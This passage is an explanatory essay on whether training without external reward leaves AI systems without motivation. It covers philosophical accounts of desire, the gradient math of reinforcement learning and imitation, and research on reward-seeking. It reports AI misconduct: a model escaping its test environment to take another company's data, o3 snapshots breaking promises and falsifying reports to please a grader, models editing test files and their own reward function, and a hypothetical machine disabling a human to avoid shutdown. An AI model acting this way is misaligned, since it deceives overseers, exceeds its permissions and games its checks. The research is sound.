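# Does training without external reward leave an AI system with no motivation to act in the real world?

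## The argument from missing reward

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot want anything unless something outside it has rewarded or punished it. On this view, a system that was never rewarded or punished would be indifferent to the real world, however intelligent it became. The claim matters for AI safety because the best-known fears about advanced systems, that they might seize resources or resist shutdown, depend on the systems wanting something. It also bears on the language models behind chatbots, which developers first train to predict text, normally without any reward.

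The puzzle often comes up in lay form. In *Why are we sure that AI will want something?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the person who opens the thread has no doubt that AI will surpass humans in reasoning, but cannot see why it would acquire a drive to do anything "without any external push to do so". Written out in steps, the argument behind the puzzle is roughly this:

1. Nothing moves a trained system to act except the rewards it received from outside.
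2. This system received no reward from outside.
3. Therefore it has no motivation.
4. Therefore it is indifferent to the real world and will not act in it.

Motivation loosely means whatever in a system moves it to act to bring about an outcome. An external reward signal is a score from outside the system that determines how strongly training reinforces its behaviour.

The argument depends on the word "except" in premise 1, which makes reward the only source of motivation. Much of the evidence people offer for the premise supports only the weaker claim that reward produces motivation. Biscuits can teach a dog to fetch, and a game-playing program comes to seek wins if wins earn it points. Step 3 does not follow from the weaker claim, because motivation might also have another source, just as a burst pipe can wet a street when it has not rained. No number of cases in which motivation followed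 reward can establish that reward is the only source. The relevant cases are those without reward, and a single clear instance of motivation among them would refute the premise.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), comes closest to defending the stronger claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that a learner has a goal only if some actions count as better than others, and that reward is what makes them better. A model that learns from text gets no feedback on what it should have said, so, he says, "There's no right thing to say." This is a good reason to think that reward gives a learner a standard for checking its actions, but less clearly a reason to think that reward supplies the only motive. A system might reliably push towards some outcome even if nobody had defined that outcome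 as correct, and we would have to observe systems to find out whether any do. Sutton himself seems to allow that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, since someone has given it that goal.

The step from 3 to 4 has a smaller gap, because a thing without motives can still do a great deal in the world. Maarten Boudry (2026), a philosopher who believes that current AI systems want almost nothing, makes this point in *What Does AI Want?* with the example of viruses, which want nothing but still do great damage. Step 4 therefore follows only if "act" means acting for the sake of an outcome.

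### How training changes a network

Whether premise 2 is true of a given system depends on how its developers trained it. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for any input. A large model has billions of parameters, which start out random, and nobody writes them by hand.

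Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters. Suppose a network receives the words "the cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The text continues with "mat", which the network gave a probability of 10%. A formula converts that probability into a number called the loss, which would have been zero if the network had been certain of "mat". The training program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all a small step that way. This makes "mat" slightly more probable after those words. The program repeats the procedure on new text an enormous number of times.

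That already describes pretraining, the first phase of making a language model. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models, which makes them a convenient example (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The team trained Olmo 3 Base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on a batch of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage, but as more text for the model to predict.

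In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but it now trains on prompts paired with responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. It learns to answer because the text it imitates consists of answers. One such model is Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a saved intermediate version listed in *Represented but misread* (2026). It writes out a chain of reasoning before it replies, although no one scored its replies during training. Reward may still have influenced the model indirectly, because part of the fine-tuning data is synthetic and the model that wrote it may have been trained with reinforcement learning.

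In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts instead of on text that somebody supplies. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes a generator that produces the attempts and a trainer that updates the parameters on them. Each attempt receives a score before the trainer uses it. For a mathematics problem, a simple program can check the answer; for open-ended conversation, developers often use a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. Gradient descent still adjusts the parameters, but it now makes high-scoring attempts more probable, whatever words they contain. Olmo 3 RL-Zero is a clean example because Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the base model without any supervised fine-tuning first.

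Even RL-Zero begins from trillions of tokens of human writing, but DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned entirely by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, began by imitating human players. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) uses the contrast between the two programs to argue for reward from the start of training.

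### Two readings of premise 2

"Received no reward" can mean that a system's training used no numerical reward (the score reading), or that the system never encountered any of the things that move living creatures to act, such as food, pain or praise (the motivator reading). People who say that a machine has never been rewarded do not always make clear which they mean, and one can be true when the other is false.

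On the score reading, premise 2 is true of Olmo 3 Base and the fine-tuned Think-SFT, but false of RL-Zero, AlphaZero and nearly every commercial chatbot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* that developers trained early models such as GPT-2 only to predict, but now add reinforcement learning. So even a sound argument that relied on the score reading would cover little besides base models.

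The boundary between training with and without external reward is also blurred. Direct preference optimization, a common stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, trains a model on pairs of answers in which a judge has preferred one to the other. *OLMo-Detect* notes that this method uses no separate reward model. Even so, an outside judgement determines which behaviour becomes more likely. Patel goes further, suggesting to Sutton that next-token prediction is a very short-range form of reinforcement learning, in which each guess is corrected. If that were right, premise 2 would be false of every language model. Sutton replies that a training text is not experience, and the formulas for reward and imitation do differ.

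The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden relies on something like the motivator reading. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, she says that people adopt goals only in relation to their needs, and that computers have no needs "and, therefore, no real goals either". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make a related argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), tracing the survival instinct to natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

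Read this way, premise 2 is true of practically every existing system, including AlphaZero. Human ratings are a doubtful case, since a rater's approval resembles praise but only a number reaches the training program. The difficulty is now with premise 1, which has to mean that only food, pain, praise and the like can move a system to act. AlphaZero has none of these, yet it steers towards victory from positions it has never met. Boden would presumably reply that victory is not a *real* goal for AlphaZero, because nothing is at stake for it. She may be right, but then the absence of motivators shows at most that the system's goals lack some further quality, not that it has no goals in the ordinary, behavioural sense. The blog post *Meh bots* (2018), on the site Conscious Entities, agrees with Boden that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but finds no convincing account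 in the lecture of why human motives are special or why computers could not have them.

Each premise is most plausible under a different reading. Premise 1 is plausible because scores shape what a reinforcement learner pursues, which is close to a truism, and premise 2 is plausible because computers have obviously never felt hunger. Anyone who accepts both premises for these reasons has switched readings between them.

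### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion also varies. In the strongest version, the system has no goals at all, where a goal is an outcome that its behaviour reliably tends to bring about across varied circumstances. In a weaker one, it has goals, but only within the training task. In the weakest, it has goals about the world but lacks initiative, so it never acts without a request.

Boden holds the no-goals version, though by goals she means real goals. Sutton holds it about text prediction, arguing that predicting tokens does not influence them and so is not "a substantive goal". Patel's reply amounts to the task-only version, since he insists that next-token prediction is a goal but concedes that it is not one about the external world. Boudry's view also mostly fits the task-only version. He distinguishes the stable, self-protective drives of evolved creatures from the "goals"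 of digital systems, which he thinks are narrow and dependent on context. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of chess programs, which do not resist being turned off, mainly because they cannot represent anything outside the chess game.

The no-initiative version is the most popular in public debate. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, writes in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that a superintelligent system would just "sit there waiting for some input from us". Kaplan also writes that AIs do not want anything at all, as though the two claims were one, and his own example shows that they are not. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and took information from another company, Hugging Face, in order to do better on the test. Kaplan stresses that it then finished its assigned task and reported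 its results. That does fit a system without initiative. It fits badly with a system whose goals stop at the edge of the task, and worse with one that has no goals, because the model worked its way past real obstacles on real computers towards a definite outcome. (Since OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, the incident says little about systems that never received a score.)

Only the no-goals version fully supports step 4. A system with task-only goals would be indifferent to the wider world as long as its task stayed separate from it. A system that merely lacks initiative need not be indifferent to anything once someone puts it to work, and people build such systems to use them. The same point comes up in the LessWrong discussion, where the questioner keeps asking why an AI would act unasked, and one person answers that the worry is instead about an AI that does the wrong thing after someone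 has switched it on.

The same distinction clarifies a well-known debate over Zador and LeCun's article, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a human might switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the human, then pressing the button is part of the best plan, even though the machine has no built-in survival instinct. LeCun answers that this self-preservation disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only foolish designers would leave out safeguards. Russell's example shows that a machine without a survival instinct may still protect itself. But his machine has a goal, so the example doesn't address the version of the argument in which the system has no goals.

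### Indifference as a default

Some defenders claim much less than steps 1 to 4. The engineer Eric Drexler first circulated his essay in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (copy forwarded to a mailing list by Keith Henson, 2025). The revised version, *The Resource Frame* (2026), is more guarded. Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in a goal-directed way. He argues only that survival drives like those that organise a living creature do not emerge by default, because training selects parameters for task performance and never for the system's own persistence. He calls what emerges instead responsive agency, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when it receives a prompt or a role.

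A claim about what happens by default can be true despite counterexamples, but premise 1 cannot. Drexler himself supplies one kind of counterexample when he lists training on human behaviour, which needs no reward, among the ways self-preserving behaviour could arise. He also thinks the burden of proof falls on his opponents, since they must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some designs do not. That seems fair for his own thesis, but it doesn't support the argument from missing reward, which is a claim about every system of a certain kind.

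"Goal agnosticism" is a related but more technical idea than Drexler's. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* applies the term to systems without "unconditional preferences about external world states". Such a system may pursue an outcome when its instructions call for it, but otherwise has no preference for that outcome. The Scientist AI proposal, associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to make AI similarly indifferent by design.

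Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the default would last. They argue that predicting a complicated world would itself require internal parts that steer, if only to direct attention to what matters for the prediction. This argument would apply to pure predictors, but so far it rests on reasoning rather than observation. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they add that training on hard problems favours persistence, whether or not anyone specified a drive to persist. That point concerns systems trained on tasks, usually with reward, so it counts more against the motivator reading than against the score reading.

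In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares calls success at long tasks and want-like behaviour "more-or-less the same fact". An unconvinced commenter proposes a way to tell them apart. A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most of X can be asked which action would produce the most of Y. If it turns to Y just as readily, it was pursuing X because it was asked about X, not because it wanted X.

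## What a reward signal does in training

According to Premise 1, only reward can move a trained system to act. But even in reinforcement learning, where reward plainly produces purposeful behaviour and the premise should look strongest, reward affects a network only by changing its parameters. Training without reward changes them by almost the same formula.

### Two update rules

In a situation s, a network with parameters θ assigns a probability π(a | s) to each available action a, and the system picks an action at random with those probabilities. Researchers call this mapping from situations to probabilities the policy. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

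REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, improves a policy by trial and error. The system takes an action and receives a reward R. The training program then computes the gradient of log π(a | s), the direction of change in the parameters that raises the probability of that action most steeply. It moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

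Developers choose the learning rate α, which controls the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more probable in situations like s, a negative reward makes it less probable, and a reward of zero changes nothing. Over many attempts, the average of these steps points towards higher expected reward. If the attempt is an answer of several hundred tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. One score at the end therefore multiplies the gradient for every token, including tokens that did not contribute to the answer's success.

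In imitation, somebody supplies the situation together with the action to copy, a*. The loss is −log π(a* | s), and one step of gradient descent on it is:

Δθ = α × 1 × ∇ log π(a* | s)

This is the first formula with the reward replaced by 1. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use it, with the actual next token as the demonstrated action.

A toy network shows how close the two rules are. It has two actions, A and B, and one adjustable score for each. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the total for both actions. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. If the system picks A and earns a reward of 1, the gradient of A's log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's score. Multiplying the gradient by the reward leaves it unchanged, so the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The probability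 of A rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. If A is instead a labelled example and there is no reward, the multiplier is still 1, so the probability of A again rises to about 0.73.

| What happened | Multiplier | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system chose A and earned a reward of 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A was the labelled example | 1 | 0.73 |
| The system chose A and earned a reward of 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
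| The system chose A and earned a reward of 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The system chose A and earned a reward of −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The lower rows show that a reward, unlike a plain label, can vary in size and can make an action less probable. Developers make heavy use of this, usually by subtracting the average score of several attempts from each attempt's own score, so that below-average attempts become less probable. If A earns 1 and B earns 0 in the toy case, the average is 0.5. Choosing A then has a multiplier of +0.5 and choosing B a multiplier of −0.5. Either choice raises the probability of A to about 0.62, so the failure changes the network as much as the success does.

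When rewards are only 1 or 0, the rules barely differ. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists a stage of "rejection-sampling" fine-tuning in the recipe for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. In rejection sampling, the developers generate many attempts, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the model on the rest as if they were demonstrations. This in effect gives each kept attempt a weight of 1 and each discarded attempt a weight of 0. The first step of this training is the same update that REINFORCE would make with those weights as rewards. Someone could truthfully describe the fine-tuning as imitation without reward, even though the model imitates only attempts that were judged successful.

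### Who produces the data

The two rules differ in where the actions come from. In imitation, they come from a dataset fixed before training starts. In reinforcement learning, they come from the network's own policy, so every update changes the data for the next one. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this changing data as a central cause of reinforcement learning's notorious instability.

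A reinforcement learner can only learn from what it tries. Suppose A starts at a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, and only A earns a reward. A single labelled example raises that probability to about 0.07. The reinforcement learner gets the same increase when it tries A, but it tries A only about once in a hundred attempts, and under the basic rule it learns nothing from the other ninety-nine.

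A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning therefore matter a great deal. If two behaviours both earn full reward, the one that the model already shows more often will receive more reinforcement, and the gap between them will grow. The research group Geodesic calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which uses a simple mathematical model to study how the starting point affects later learning. A language model's starting point comes from pretraining and fine-tuning, so reward can select and strengthen tendencies that the model learned through imitation.

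A reward signal also lets training favour actions for their consequences. When a model in reinforcement learning submits a program, a computer runs it, and the reward depends on what the program does. An action can thus become more probable *because of its effects*, even if no designer had thought of it. This cannot happen in training on a fixed dataset, because the model's outputs have no effects that training could favour. If a model in pretraining gives "mat" a high probability, for example, the next piece of training text is the same as it would have been anyway. Formal work on harmless predictors makes this independence from consequences an explicit requirement, called consequence-invariance.

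A fixed dataset may still record what worked for somebody else. Advertisers keep the slogans that sell and drop the rest, so a network trained to imitate advertising copies behaviour already shaped by its consequences for advertisers. A system can therefore get no feedback on its own outputs and still learn from data that carries traces of success and failure.

The distinction matters more for current systems than it used to. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computation overall than pretraining, with training spread over about a million task environments. One recent model, Beam, was pretrained for under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips. It made more than 100 million attempts during the reinforcement learning. Lambert also doubts that a "true base model", with almost no trained-in reasoning ability,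 still exists.

### Is reward what the trained system pursues?

In both formulas the multiplier is outside the network. The training program uses R to set how far to move the parameters, and under REINFORCE the network need never receive R as an input. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, starts from this point in his much-discussed 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. He therefore rejects the inference, which many people drew from textbook descriptions of reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward, that a very capable agent would end up caring about reward itself.

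Turner's main example is a robot that a human trains by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in the bin. At each press, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the press reinforces those computations. Later the robot learns that the button triggers the updates, but nothing in its training has reinforced acting to get the button pressed. Turner thinks that a robot which has come to steer towards tidy rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and no longer tidies.

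To avoid a dispute over definitions, Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. His first claim is that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents whose primary aim is reward in this sense. His second is that a reward function, unlike a utility function, does not rank outcomes by how good they are. In reward shaping, for example, developers often reward a robot for moving towards a ball because this helps it learn to kick, although nobody values the movement itself.

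Turner argues that selecting a system for something does not, in general, imply that the system pursues it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly do not pursue it. One early commenter on the essay granted that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but pointed out that developers use gradient descent precisely to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner also answers that selection for reward is equally selection for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

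That second answer seems right but incomplete. If reward, goal and red object always coincide in training, the data do not rule out a reward-pursuing agent either. What the agent pursues then depends on which of the three is easiest for the network to learn, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Agents that plan with a reward model

A stronger objection concerns model-based agents. REINFORCE is model-free, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly without building a model of the environment. A model-based agent learns to predict what each action would lead to, including how much reward would follow, and then searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. For such an agent, "maximising reward" seems to describe literally what the program does each time it acts.

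Turner concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward, maximizes reward by construction. He expects that it would kill its operators and seize its own reward channel, but he denies that any practical training method approaches it. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms. He still expects no reward optimization from systems like AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves and uses a trained network to evaluate the positions they lead to. He suspects that whether a system optimizes reward depends on how much of its computation comes from search while it is running.

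So the thesis, as he now states it, is about a class of algorithms. Within the wider class, the planning agent is an awkward example to cite in support of premise 1, because its search maximises the output of an internal component, the learned reward model. Reward shaped that model during training, but the model is what drives the agent's planning. If the developers froze the model and stopped sending rewards, the agent would go on planning for whatever the model rates highly.

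### Turner's later verdict

Turner has since revisited his claims because people asked whether the frequent "reward hacking" of language models had refuted them. He thinks the question confuses specification gaming with reward optimization. Most of what people call reward hacking is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into its program. Reward optimization would mean pursuing the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function.

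Turner stands by his claims that nothing in the definition of reward makes it an agent's target and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He also judges that the evidence so far supports his empirical claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude in stages to edit its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

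But he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and he has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward and about AI systems that crave it. It may start with some tendency to act like those systems, which reward can then strengthen. This concession is substantial because nearly all of today's most capable agents start as language models.

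Turner has also said he would change his mind if he saw a system that prefers reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, tries to influence the reward signal, and developed these behaviors through ordinary training without instructions or demonstrations. A transcript of a model saying it wants a high reward would not be enough. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

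### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports the most informative experiment so far. It tests how models behave instead of relying on what they write about their reasons. A model pursuing the approval of its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) behaves identically to one pursuing the developer's intention, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. The researchers therefore altered what the models "believed" about the grader, meaning the information in their parameters that guides their behaviour, and checked whether the behaviour followed.

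They did this by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, which all presupposed some false fact. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy of the same model trained on a set with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what each party preferred and never depicted an AI system complying, so the models had no such behaviour to copy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account on OpenAI's blog, gives the resulting measure as a subtraction:

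grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users do not − rate when users want them and the grader does not

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and a model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. The documents mention both parties' tastes because, in early trials that mentioned only one, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that started to write comprehensions might have been trying to please users.

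Højmark and colleagues first tried the measure on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks it identified the right party each time, and for a model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points. The measure worked less well for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training of that model.

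They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshots, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later snapshots had only become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

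The team also tested a choice with more at stake than coding style. They wrote documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its assignment.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
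|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The late snapshot already broke its promise at about the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents, so they did not create that dishonesty. Where the model was honest, its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its word and left the task unfinished about nine times in ten.

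More direct evidence came from tests built to reveal reward-seeking, in which the o3 snapshots wrote about graders in roughly 30% of their transcripts. In one example the team chose as an illustration, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Training that rewards cheating also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Averaged over the opposing parties, the grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

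The late o3 snapshot comes closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer than anything he had considered, because it gave up a task to do what it thought the grader rewarded. However, it did not tamper with a reward signal, and the documents may have brought out some independent regard for honesty in the model. Højmark and colleagues also use a broader definition than Turner's. They count a model as reward-seeking if it follows the grader for any reason, including to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward in particular.

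The result may also be specific to o3. The team studied only one training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, using the published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too light to produce it. Olmo may also not have absorbed the invented documents, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own method many times and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Until someone tests more models, the safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning can make a model seek its grader's approval but doesn't always do so.

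### Why varied training might favour it

The difference between models may come from how varied their training was. *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen in a toy mathematical model, which divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward process and those that rely on task-specific skills. Whichever kind scores better becomes more frequent, and the system gets better at whichever kind it uses more. In a single environment, task-specific skills may well become dominant. But reasoning about the reward process can carry over from one environment to another, which task-specific skills often cannot, so beyond some level of variety this reasoning becomes dominant even if it was rare at the start.

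The conclusion depends on assumptions that *Physics of RL* admits are unrealistic. Reasoning about reward has to give some advantage on average and transfer at least as well as ordinary skills. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that ordinary improvement at the task doesn't help the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. Without that assumption, reward-seeking would emerge more easily. Commenters also objected that arithmetic transfers across many tasks but is not reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies, including but not limited to reward-seeking.

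Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team checked the framework across different training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that variety favours reward-seeking. If the hypothesis is right, developers may be moving towards the conditions that most favour reward-seeking, since they now train on about a million environments.

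### What is left of premise 1

Even if all future systems ended up seeking their graders' approval, that would not give Premise 1 any more support, because only cases without reward test it.

Suppose one copy of the toy two-action network chose A and earned a reward of 1, while another only received A as a labelled example. The two copies now have identical parameters and will behave identically in every situation. If the reward gave the first copy some slight motivation towards A, the second copy has it too, unless motivation depends on a system's history as well as its present make-up. A defender of the premise could say that it does, but a lack of motivation would then no longer be a good reason to infer indifference to the real world, because the unmotivated copy would do everything in the world that the motivated one does.

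A defender's better reply is that one update may be the same under both rules, but a whole course of training will not be, because only the reinforcement learner gets feedback on the effects of its actions. Perhaps goals come from that feedback, and a network that only copies will acquire habits but no goals. The premise then becomes that a trained system gets goals only from training on the consequences of its own actions. Leaving out external reward would matter because it usually removes that feedback too, although a learner that computes its own reward, for instance from curiosity, would still have it.

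The two update rules don't refute this narrower claim, but they do show that training changes a network even without reward. In the o3 experiment, the model was trained on invented documents by next-token prediction, without reward, and its rate of broken promises ranged from 9% to 87% depending on the documents used. Presumably the documents redirected an aim that reinforcement learning had already supplied or strengthened. Testing the narrower claim would require studying systems trained only by imitation and deciding what in their behaviour would count as an aim.

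## What counts as motivation

Philosophers mostly treat what counts as an aim as a question about desire. Many use "desire" for any mental state that moves a creature to act. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* connects this usage with the Humean theory of motivation, according to which nobody is motivated without a desire. Opponents hold that a belief can be enough, such as the belief that something is one's duty. If the Humeans are right, premise 1 is a claim about where desires come from, and its truth depends on what a desire is.

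### Four accounts of desire

The most widely held account of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), ties it to action. In its simplest form, a creature desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that bring the outcome about. But then a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The usual fix adds beliefs, so that desiring an outcome means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to produce it. Someone who wants a mango will try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. She keeps this disposition, and so still wants a mango, while she is asleep. An example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe is a problem for this version too. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief makes him serve that way, though he doesn't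 want to double-fault. Some philosophers therefore add that a mental state is a desire for an outcome only if its function is to bring that outcome about.

Timothy Schroeder, the main defender of a reward-based account of desire, holds that to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Nora desires tea, for example, if registering that she has tea reinforces whatever she did to get it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists action, pleasure and reward-based learning as the main candidates for what desire is, and he treats the first two as only its normal consequences. "Reward" here mainly means a cause of reinforcement and need not be pleasant, according to the review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

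Other philosophers think desire requires feeling. On the pleasure-based account, desiring an outcome means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about and displeasure when it seems not to have. Galen Strawson supports this account by imagining beings who can feel but were never able to act. They would seem to want what would please them, even though they have no dispositions to act. Boden's view that machines cannot care belongs with these views, but she ties caring to needs.

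Daniel Dennett starts instead from the observer who attributes beliefs and desires to a thing. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method of prediction called the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in rich detail really does have beliefs and desires. He excludes cases like a lectern, which we could predict will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. We already knew that it would stay there, so the attribution gives us no new predictive power.

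### Boden's argument that machines do not care

Boden argued that computers have no real goals because they have no needs, and needs are what make anyone care about a goal. In *Robot says*, her 2018 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, she argued that this lack of needs and cravings, not a lack of intelligence, stands in the way of all-powerful AI. Robots "certainly won't want to" take over, she wrote, because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". The New York Times quoted both lines to convey her position in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025).

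The premise that computers have no needs has drawn most of the criticism. Decoherency's *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), a blogger's response to the essay, asks what grounds anyone has for saying that a future AI won't have needs. A commenter at Conscious Entities thinks some machines already have them, since a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for its charger when its battery runs low does just what a hungry animal does. Another commenter replies that the vacuum cleaner is an elaborate arrangement of switches, and that it "wants" electricity only as a lamp wants to shine. The commenters mean different things by "need". The vacuum cleaner has a need if that means a condition a system must maintain to keep working. It presumably doesn't if a need must also be felt, but then Boden's argument rests on feeling rather than on needs.

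An argument that rests on feeling faces a dilemma, which Conscious Entities raises about the felt quality of hunger. If the feeling helps to cause what a hungry person does, it is part of the natural causal order, and nothing in principle stops a machine from having it or something that does the same job. If the feeling causes nothing, its absence gives no reason to expect different behaviour. Boden could accept the first option and deny that any present machine has a substitute, but that would be a claim about how present machines behave, which observation could refute.

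Boden also criticises Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist known for arguing that advanced AI systems would develop drives such as self-preservation. In a passage that Decoherency quotes, she says he begs the question by assuming that AI systems can have goals "in the same (caring) sense that we do". But his conclusion doesn't depend on caring. Russell's coffee-fetching machine, for example, would protect itself without feeling anything about coffee. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, divides caring about someone into three parts: being motivated to act for their good, attending to how they are doing, and feeling fear or relief on their behalf. A machine might have the first two parts without the third.

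### Four test cases

The four accounts agree about most human desires, so it takes odder cases to separate them.

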